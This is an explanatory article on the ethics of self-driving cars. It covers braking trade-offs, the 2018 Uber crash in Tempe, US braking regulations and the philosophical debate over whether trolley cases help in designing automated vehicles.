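# The Ethics of Automated Machines and Progress in Philosophy: The Case of Self-Driving Cars

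## What does it mean to apply ethics to a machine?

A self-driving car performs the whole driving task, at least on some roads and in some conditions. It sets its speed, keeps its distance from a cyclist, and brakes or continues when something moves at the kerb. Each of these choices affects how likely someone is to be hurt, and who. The ethics of automated machines is the study of how such choices should be made, and of what the people who build and license the machines owe to the people put at risk. It belongs to applied ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions, and cars have been its most discussed example since about 2012. Engineers and lawyers have written much of the literature alongside philosophers.

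Supporters often present the field as a case in which philosophy makes practical progress. The headline of *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, states this claim outright. North Carolina State University's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) makes a milder one. It reports that researchers tested a method for studying moral judgements in traffic on philosophers, and hoped to use the resulting data to train the software of self-driving cars.

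For the claim to hold, four things must be true. Driving must raise questions that better sensors and more crash data cannot settle. Philosophers must have reached answers, or at least ruled some out, that engineers and lawmakers would not have found as quickly without them. There must be documented use of a philosophical conclusion in a law, a standard or a product (uptake), because a law can match a philosopher's conclusion by coincidence. And the roads must be safer, or their risks more fairly shared, as a result. Anyone who equates progress with convergence, meaning growing agreement among philosophers on the true answer to a question, will want more than that, while Brake (2017), in *Making Philosophical Progress*, also counts new concepts and better-chosen topics.

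### How the car drives

The hardware and software that operate a self-driving car, which regulations call the automated driving system, repeat a cycle many times a second. Engineers usually divide this cycle into sensing, prediction, planning and control. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is just under three seconds away from a pedestrian standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead.

In sensing, software turns raw readings from cameras, radar and often lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. It might identify an object as probably a person who is probably standing still. In prediction, the software estimates the probability of each thing an object might do, such as a pedestrian waiting or stepping out. Prediction is difficult. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall 2014) gives the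 example of the "flying pass", in which a driver rushes up to a stopped queue and swings into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until the driver swings out, the maneuver looks just like the start of a rear-end crash, and a car that dodged every such threat would itself be a danger.

Planning comes next. The software generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, such as holding speed, easing off, braking hard or moving out a little. It discards any path that breaks a constraint, a limit that the software may not cross whatever the benefit. It scores the rest with a cost function, a formula that adds up factors such as collision risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest score. The control stage turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again with new readings.

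Most of the ethical questions arise in planning, because someone has to decide how to weigh a two per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian against the certainty of jolting the passengers and surprising the driver behind. Some newer systems train one neural network to do several of the steps at once, so no engineer writes that weighting down. The system's behaviour still reflects a weighting, which results from the driving examples and scoring that the developer chose for training.

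Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars already have, controls much less than a self-driving system does. It brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted. The driver has already chosen the speed, the lane and the gap to the car ahead, and the system intervenes only in the last second or two, usually just by braking. Its designers do face a moral choice about how likely a collision must be before it brakes. But in a self-driving car, the system also makes the earlier choices, such as whether to reach a crossing at 50 km/h or 35 km/h.

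### A decision made in advance

Drivers in an emergency mostly react, but Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that the logic an automated car follows in a crash is written months or years earlier. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that this changes who is responsible for the outcome. In his view, a startled driver who swerves into oncoming traffic may deserve forgiveness, but the programmer and the manufacturer had more time and owe a better decision. The law may come to reflect this difference. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, courts don't ask panicked drivers why they chose one action over another just before a crash, but a plaintiff's lawyer can ask the lead software designer that question.

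A human driver's reflex affects one crash, and the next driver will react differently, but the same code goes into every car of a model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related point in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, that people often fail to act on the principles they profess, whereas a programmed choice takes effect as written. Rare cases also become common at this scale. Americans drive about 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, by the figure Goodall uses, so if the same software drove all that distance, a situation that arises once in ten million kilometres would arise some 480,000 times a year.

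Contrasting a driver's reflex with a designer's deliberate choice can mislead. A designer sets a policy for a type of situation without knowing who will be in it, and so does not pick a victim. This is more like setting a speed limit or the length of an amber light than like being a driver with a lot of time to think. Public authorities have made such choices for a century, mostly without describing them as ethical choices.

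Handing control back to a human does not reliably spare the designer from choosing how the car should act in an emergency, because the handover takes time. Highway design guidance that Goodall cites allows a driver 7 to 14 seconds to take in an unusual situation at 100 km/h, and in one test-track study a quarter of the participants read while the car steered itself. Lin cites simulator work in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds, while a typical accident leaves one or two. Braking is often right, but on a wet road with a tailgater it can cause a crash. Obeying traffic law to the letter can also cause crashes. In Lin's article for The Atlantic, *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, a car stops dead for a small branch because going round it would mean crossing a double yellow line, and the human drivers behind run into it. Even perfect engineering would not remove the problem. Goodall imagines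 a flawless car boxed in at a red light, with a distracted truck driver coming up behind.

### Four moral theories

A designer who accepts that there is a choice to make needs a way to make it. Philosophers have several general theories of right action, and a case that Lin discusses is useful for comparing them. A car is about to crash and can only swerve into one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without.

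Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures results by total well-being. The theory suits software because a computer can multiply harms by their probabilities and choose the act with the smallest total. Lin gives an example in which a school bus is partly in the car's lane on a cliff road. If a collision would put 30 people at risk, each with a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would be expected to kill only the car's occupant, so the car should drive off the cliff. In the motorcycle case, by the same calculation, the car should hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this penalises that rider for taking care.

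Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better overall result. People have rights, and Immanuel Kant's formula forbids treating a person merely as a means. In driving software, a duty becomes a constraint, and a defender of this view could say that wearing a helmet never justifies steering a car at someone. Rules can cause trouble because a computer applies them literally. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being. Goodall notes that a car bound by this law could not brake suddenly to avoid a collision, because the passengers would suffer whiplash.

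Contractualism asks which principles people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon weighs the objections person by person instead of adding them together. A rider who wears a helmet has a strong objection to a rule that steers cars towards riders with helmets. John Rawls similarly held that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing which position they would occupy, an idea that recurs in work on how to distribute crash risk.

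Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and holds that the right act is what a person of good judgement would do. A car has no real character, so the theory applies to the engineers, or to the model driver whose conduct the software should match. In the case of the two motorcyclists, it implies little more than that a good driver would have left more room, though designers may find this the most useful answer of the four.

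Philosophers have not agreed on any one of these theories, and people tend to mix them in practice. Goodall expected the same for self-driving cars, citing Sven Ove Hansson's observation that radiation protection already combines theories. An exposure needs a justification, safety officers try to optimise the overall balance of dose and benefit, and no individual may receive more than a fixed dose.

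### The trolley problem

The trolley problem, the best-known puzzle in this area, began in an argument about abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) examines the thesis that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, something it would be wrong to aim at. Catholic moralists used this thesis to explain why a surgeon may perform a hysterectomy that will also kill the fetus, but may not crush a fetus's skull to save a woman in labour.

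Foot tested the doctrine by comparing cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on the first track and one is on the second, and anyone in the tram's path will be killed. In the other, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases the choice is between one death and five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one workman and are appalled at the judge.

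The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation, since the judge needs the man's death and the driver does not. If the man on the track found a foothold and survived as the tram passed, the driver would not then kill him. Foot had once thought such arguments conclusive but came to prefer another account. On this account, people have negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever happens, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, which is much harder to justify.

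Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976 and returned to it in a longer article, *The Trolley Problem* (1985), which compares the driver with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Foot's principle handles both cases well. Thomson then supposes that the driver has fainted and a passer-by standing at a switch can turn the trolley. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so Foot's principle implies that he should leave the switch alone. But Thomson thought it plain that he may throw it.

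Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley because doing so makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and because turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley also shifts the threat from five to one, but shoving him itself violates his rights. She rejected the explanation that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. If the side track looped back to the main one, so that only the body of the man on it stopped the trolley from reaching the five, the bystander would need that man just as the surgeon needs the donor, and Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

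Strictly, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why it seems permissible to kill one person to save five in some cases and not in others. Foot and Thomson used it to find out which distinctions lie behind people's moral judgements, not to advise vehicle designers. The puzzle remains unsolved. In the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Lillehammer reports that Thomson later decided the bystander may not throw the switch after all, and the contributors still disagree about it. Journalists and engineers often use the name more loosely for any dilemma situation, one in which every available manoeuvre endangers someone's life. There is a separate dispute about whether the cases help designers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) is sceptical, while *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* offers a qualified defence.

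### From machine ethics to cars

Philosophers were applying such cases to machines well before the first papers on how a self-driving car should crash. Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, took shape around a 2005 symposium of AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence. The symposium's topics ranged from Asimov's laws to the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (AAAI, 2005). A year later, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opened with Foot's trolley and asked what a computer should do in the driver's place, with driverless metro trains in mind. Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) contrasts top-down methods, which start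 from a moral theory, with bottom-up methods, which learn from examples.

James Moor supplied the vocabulary that many later writers use. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) describes ethical impact agents as machines whose actions merely have moral consequences. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, as an aircraft's ground-proximity warning does. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to varied situations and resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents also have consciousness and free will, as adult humans do. Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents. Under this scheme, automatic emergency braking is implicit, and a planner with moral weights in its cost function falls somewhere between implicit and explicit. Moor also held that programming abstract ideas can refine them, so building such machines might improve ethics.

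The early programs were small. One called Jeremy asked its user to estimate the intensity, duration and probability of an outcome's utility, then multiplied the three estimates. A successor, MedEthEx, learned from medical test cases and calibrated its verdicts against expert judgement.

Self-driving cars entered the discussion in 2012 and 2013, largely through magazines. In The New Yorker, the psychologist Gary Marcus described an automated car meeting an out-of-control bus on a bridge. Lin (2013) asked whether it would matter if self-driving cars reduced the number of deaths but killed different people from those who die now. He thought this might well be acceptable, even on a duty-based view, because nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident.

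Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia and not a philosopher, then turned the subject into an engineering problem. He knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. In his version of the bridge case the car can go over the edge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past and risk a worse collision if the bus does not correct its course. He wrote a simple function for scoring each path:

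f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The sum is the path's expected harm. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest part technically, while assigning severities is the hardest morally because it means putting deaths, injuries and property damage on one scale.

Goodall doubted that philosophers could supply that scale. He quoted the philosopher Anthony Beavers, who wrote that after two millennia "there is still no consensus on how to determine moral right and wrong". Goodall proposed starting with rules that almost everyone already accepts: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Machine learning would then train the software on human judgements, within those rules, and later software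 would also be able to explain its decisions in ordinary language. He wanted ethicists to help agree on the rules, along with lawyers, engineers and manufacturers. But rules that almost everyone already accepts are weak evidence of philosophical progress, so the case for progress has to rest on questions that common sense cannot settle.

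## What moral choices does a decision to brake involve?

Everyone agrees that a car should stop for a person in its path. Braking still raises a hard moral question because the software has only a probability that a person is there, and it may have to act while that probability is still low. Braking for a hazard that is not there (needless braking) jolts the passengers and can cause the driver behind to hit the car. Failing to brake for a real hazard (missed braking) can kill someone. With a given set of sensors, changing the probability at which the car brakes makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

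### The braking threshold

Suppose that braking hard always costs an expected harm h, mostly from jolts and rear-end crashes. Let p be the chance that a person is in the path and H the harm of hitting that person, and suppose that braking always prevents the collision. Braking then costs h whether or not anyone is there, while driving on costs pH on average. This is Goodall's sum of severity times probability with only two options to compare. A designer who wants the least expected harm will have the car brake when pH is greater than h, which means when

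p > h/H

If a collision does 100 units of harm (H) and a hard stop does 2 (h), the car should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 2 per cent. Only the ratio of h to H matters. This threshold may seem surprisingly cautious, because at a probability of exactly 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 hard stops would be made when nobody was there. But those 50 stops would cause 100 units of harm, as much as the one collision they prevented would have caused. A designer who finds so many false alarms intolerable has to argue that h is higher than 2 or that H is lower than 100.

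Crash data can show how often hard braking leads to a rear-end crash and how badly people are hurt, but not how many whiplash injuries are as bad as one death, or whether a passenger's injury matters more than a stranger's. Suppose that all of h falls on the passengers, and that the manufacturer counts harm to them double because they are its customers. Then h becomes 4 and the threshold rises to 4 per cent. At a probability of 3 per cent, this car drives on where an impartial one would brake, and so imposes an expected harm of 3 on the pedestrian to spare its passengers an expected harm of 2. An engineer who raises the threshold after complaints about jerky rides produces the same behaviour, even if nobody at the company has decided that passengers matter more.

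Braking often reduces the harm of a collision without preventing it, so the formula should use B, the amount of harm that braking would prevent if a person is there. The car should then brake when p > h/B. If there is only room to cut the harm from 100 to 60, B is 40 and the threshold for hard braking is 5 per cent. Easing off early might cause a harm of only 0.1 and prevent a harm of 20, in which case it is worth doing at any probability above 0.5 per cent. A well-designed car would therefore slow a little on slight evidence and brake hard on stronger evidence, instead of waiting until it was sure.

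### Choosing a speed before anyone appears

Sometimes the important choice comes before there is anything to detect. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian crossing until the car is 15 metres away. The system takes half a second to react and then slows at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs this distance to stop:

0.5v + v²/(2 × 7)

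The car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 11.4 metres per second (41 km/h) or less. At any higher speed, it cannot stop in time for someone who steps out just as the car comes into view. At 50 km/h, it travels almost 7 metres before the brakes act, has about 8 metres left, and hits the person at about 32 km/h. Lowering the braking threshold would not help, because even a car that braked at the first glimpse of the person would be going too fast to stop.

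Slowing from 50 km/h to 41 km/h over a 50-metre stretch delays each car by about 0.8 seconds. If someone steps out at the wrong moment once in a million passes, the drivers together lose nearly 220 hours for each collision they prevent. A utilitarian would compare that total with the injury. Scanlon's approach compares people one by one, and no single driver can complain much about 0.8 seconds. But the same reasoning would also justify driving at 20 km/h, because a person might step out only 5 metres ahead, and slower still for someone closer. Every speed above a crawl leaves some risk to pedestrians, and whoever sets the speed decides how much, even if they think they are only keeping to the limit.

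The answer also depends on assumptions about the car and the road. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the safe speed past the van falls to about 33 km/h. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to slow to about 27 km/h even on a dry road, and at 50 km/h would reach the crossing before touching the brake. The designer of a self-driving car therefore has to decide who benefits from the computer's quicker reactions. The car can keep to the speed a careful human would choose and make the crossing much safer, or drive faster and leave pedestrians with the same protection as before.

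Some planning software now calculates such speeds as the car drives. Hidden crossings are also far more common than dilemma situations, which is one reason some philosophers think they should pay more attention to everyday driving.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

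| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
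| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer round; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had slowed only slightly before then, mostly for a planned right turn and not in response to her.

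Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed braking for one second in emergencies, which they defined as situations that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator, although the engineers were relying on the operator to step in. If the hazard remained after that second and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent one, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

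Uber told the NTSB that it added the suppression out of concern that false alarms might set off "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. A rear-end crash does not prove that the car in front braked needlessly, but it is the kind of harm that h stands for.

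Not braking hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact is harder to defend. This sets B in the threshold to zero whenever the car cannot avoid the collision completely. The car would then brake fully for a person it could just miss, but only gently for one it could have slowed to 10 km/h before hitting. The braking limits also mattered in Tempe. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at the full 7 m/s² from the moment the suppression began would have cut the impact speed to under 30 km/h. Keeping to the 5 m/s³ limit as well would have left it at around 50 km/h.

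The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have done better, but it was turned off. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are optimistic.

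By the last 1.2 seconds, though, the software had missed its best chance to stop the car. At 3.9 seconds from impact, the car was about 74 metres away, and with a half-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s² it could have stopped in less than 40. It did not slow, because each time the software reclassified the object ahead, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions. The software therefore treated a person moving steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still. The NTSB also found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

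Designing for people who cross only where the law permits affects who gets protection, even if it seems like a technical simplification. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and tests found methamphetamine in a blood sample. But it was foreseeable that somebody would cross there. Brick paving on the central reservation looked like a path, and the nearest marked crossing was more than 100 metres away. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in a day, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number.

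The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings to see whether they were watching the road. The braking rule accepted more missed braking to avoid needless braking, which made sense only if the operator could be relied on, and Uber had done little to ensure that.

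Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have been a gentler stop than any possible at 1.2 seconds, and less dangerous to anyone following.

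### A legal standard for automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars involves the same trade-off, and a regulator has settled part of it. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians as well as for vehicles ahead. The final rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, explains why the agency did not leave the matter to the market. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit low-speed systems voluntarily, and by 2022 about 90 per cent of new light vehicles had some form of automatic braking. But most deaths occur above 40 km/h, beyond the speeds the promise covered. NHTSA also doubted that carmakers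 would adopt pedestrian braking as quickly, since it protects people outside the car.

An amendment of November 2024, published under the same title in the Federal Register (2024), gives the operating speeds. The brakes must act when a collision is imminent at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, or below 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The Uber car approached Herzberg at 72 km/h, just inside the range for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must avoid touching a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. Some pedestrian tests take place in darkness, when 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths occur. The car must also warn the driver before a collision and show when the system has a fault.

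Two further tests deal with needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over a trench, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking in either test. These tests can catch a system that reacts badly to metal in the road or to cars at the kerb, both known causes of false alarms, but they are much less likely to catch rare faults. A car that braked for nothing once every 50,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass, and a typical owner would still experience the fault every few years. The standard is stricter about missed braking, requiring the car to avoid contact in a range of scenarios. That is a sensible balance if h is small compared with H, but it leaves carmakers to find out how often their systems brake for nothing on real roads.

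NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at roughly $350 million a year, a little over $20 a vehicle. Even ignoring the injuries, that is less than $1 million for each life saved.

Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. Small manufacturers would still get an extra year, as in the original rule. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The agency was more hopeful in 2024, because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided the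 dummy car and the mannequin, even at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. It is now asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of braking that surprises drivers. The proposal was still open for comment in early December 2026.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, safety and insurance organisations, notes that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. It also finds the delay puzzling while the government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

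NHTSA estimates that the standard would save about 362 lives a year once every car on the road complies, so each model year of cars should save about that many over its lifetime. If two model years fall short, up to about 700 more people could die, minus those carmakers would save without the deadline. But if the systems are not ready, complying early would cause more needless braking, and some drivers might lose trust in the technology and switch it off where they can. NHTSA's announcement includes no estimate of either harm, so it is hard to tell whether the agency has changed its view of the evidence or of how much each kind of error matters.

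### Brake tests for cars without drivers

FMVSS 127 specifies when an ordinary car's brakes must act. For self-driving cars, the US government has so far worked on the simpler question of whether the brakes work when the software calls for them. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to FMVSS 135, the general brake standard for cars and light trucks, which dates from 1995 and was written on the assumption that every car has a brake pedal. Under the proposal, a vehicle that no human will ever drive would not need one. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, testers would measure such a vehicle's stopping distance from when the system sends the electronic command to brake, rather than from when a foot presses a pedal. The command would have to come from equipment on board, so a remote operator could not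 be the only one able to stop the car.

The required stopping distances stay the same. According to an engineer's article in Automotive Testing Technology International, a car with cold brakes must still stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s². With hot brakes, it must stop within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive stops. Because engineers have not agreed on which electronic signal corresponds to a driver's panic stop, each manufacturer would specify its own.

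None of this tests whether the software sends the brake command at the right time. Police calculated that the Uber car in Tempe could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so its brakes were more than good enough, but the software did not use them. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that the change ensures that these cars can stop "when commanded" and that the agency is developing separate requirements for real driving situations. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, noted at the end of June that NHTSA had not yet proposed any substantive performance standard for automated driving systems.

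On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a planned voluntary scheme in which companies would have reported on their self-driving operations in exchange for possible exemptions from existing standards. Industry groups had objected to the reporting burden, and NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted the scheme to be compulsory. For now, federal safety standards let developers choose the probability threshold at which a self-driving car brakes and the speed at which it passes a parked van. NHTSA can still investigate unsafe behaviour as a defect and oversee a recall, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

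## Is the trolley problem a useful guide to designing self-driving cars?

When people began to ask what should guide a self-driving car's choices, many compared those choices to the trolley problem. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, dates newspapers' interest in the comparison to around 2015. Philosophers have argued since then about whether the comparison is useful.

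A trolley case, as distinct from the trolley problem, is a single story such as that of the bystander at the switch. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) sets three conditions for a trolley case: a collision is unavoidable, the agent can still choose who suffers, and the agent knows for certain the outcome of each choice. A designer might look for the right verdict in such a case and program the car to copy it, or might compare several cases to learn which considerations matter and apply those to the car. Most of the critics' objections seriously weaken the first approach but weaken the second much less.

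### Do such crashes happen?

Goodall, who had proposed scoring crash paths by severity and probability, was arguing against trolley cases by 2016. In Himmelreich's summary, Goodall objects that the cases offer two options where a real car has more, assume certainty about the surroundings and the outcomes, and are rare. Himmelreich rejects the last objection because even rare situations will eventually occur. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White agree in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) that a car will crash in some way whether or not its programmers thought about how.

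Himmelreich himself doubts that a case can easily meet two conditions of a trolley problem at once, namely that the software has a real choice and that the two harms are equal. Suppose a person appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can only hit the person or hit the wall. If the car is slow enough for the software to make a real choice, hitting the wall will probably injure the passenger but not kill them, so the harms are no longer equal. If the car is fast enough for the crash to kill the passenger, the software probably has too little control to choose. Rebecca Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), arguing that the best response in all such cases is the car's best emergency stop, so a real car never faces the dilemma.

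Rough arithmetic suggests that dilemmas are still possible. A car at 100 km/h that detects people 45 metres ahead has about 31 metres left after a half-second reaction. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it hits them at about 66 km/h. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 25 metres, so the car could steer round them, perhaps into someone standing at the roadside. But few roads have both pedestrians and traffic at 100 km/h, and at 50 km/h the same car would stop well before reaching them.

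Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that even if Davnall were right and no car ever met a trolley case, that would not make the cases irrelevant. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law accurately describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect one another in many real gases. Keeling thinks trolley cases can isolate moral considerations in the same way.

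Keeling considers the claim, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, Thomson's surgeon would have to cut up the healthy man for his organs. Keeling also gives a road case, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but deflect the motorcycle. Minimising harm would require ramming him, but Keeling thinks it is surely permissible to brake. Something besides total harm must therefore matter, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

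De Freitas and his colleagues could answer that they were setting a goal for engineers, not offering a complete theory of right action. Companies probably do not need a thought experiment to learn that their cars should not ram motorcyclists. It is also unclear when a car counts as merely letting something happen. According to *The New Trolley Problem*, that depends on how people think of the cars' behaviour, what kinds of cars companies build, and what the public expects of those who put them on the road. If people came to rely on self-driving cars to shield pedestrians, braking in Keeling's example might look less like standing by.

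### Who decides, and who is to blame

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) gives three reasons to resist the analogy between the trolley problem and self-driving cars. The first is that the person at the switch decides alone, has to act at once, and may consider only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, carmakers, ethicists and ordinary citizens all have a stake in how a car should behave, and they decide this together well in advance, using any consideration they think relevant.

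In *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, Peter Königs accepts this difference. He concludes that we cannot infer that a trade-off is wrong in a crash just because it is wrong in a similar-looking trolley case, since the crash will nearly always have other features that matter. But if trolley cases had established a principle, for instance that intending a death is worse than foreseeing one, it would be odd if that principle stopped applying because a committee was using it in advance.

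Himmelreich draws a stronger conclusion from the fact that the decision is collective. People disagree deeply about trolley cases, and a society has to find rules its members can live with despite that disagreement. He regards finding such rules as a political problem, and thinks trolley cases invite a moral answer to it. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the rules but denies that acceptance is enough, because a society might accept an immoral rule. He adds that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. His main target is the idea that adding up everyone's preferences should fix the answer. Nyholm notes that Himmelreich had in mind something closer to Rawls's hope for an agreement that people with different moral outlooks could each support. On that reading, Himmelreich and Keeling are fairly close, since people would still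 need moral arguments to reach such an agreement.

The second difference Nyholm and Smids identify is responsibility. They cite the philosopher Allen Wood, who observed that the law would normally forbid a bystander to touch a railway's points and hold the bystander criminally responsible for any resulting death. Trolley cases leave this out, but after a real crash people immediately ask whose fault it was. Fault may also affect what the car should do. Antti Kauppinen argues that if one person's recklessness created the danger, that person may fairly bear more of the risk. Frances Kamm, a leading contributor to the trolley literature, makes nearly the same point, noting that the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent.

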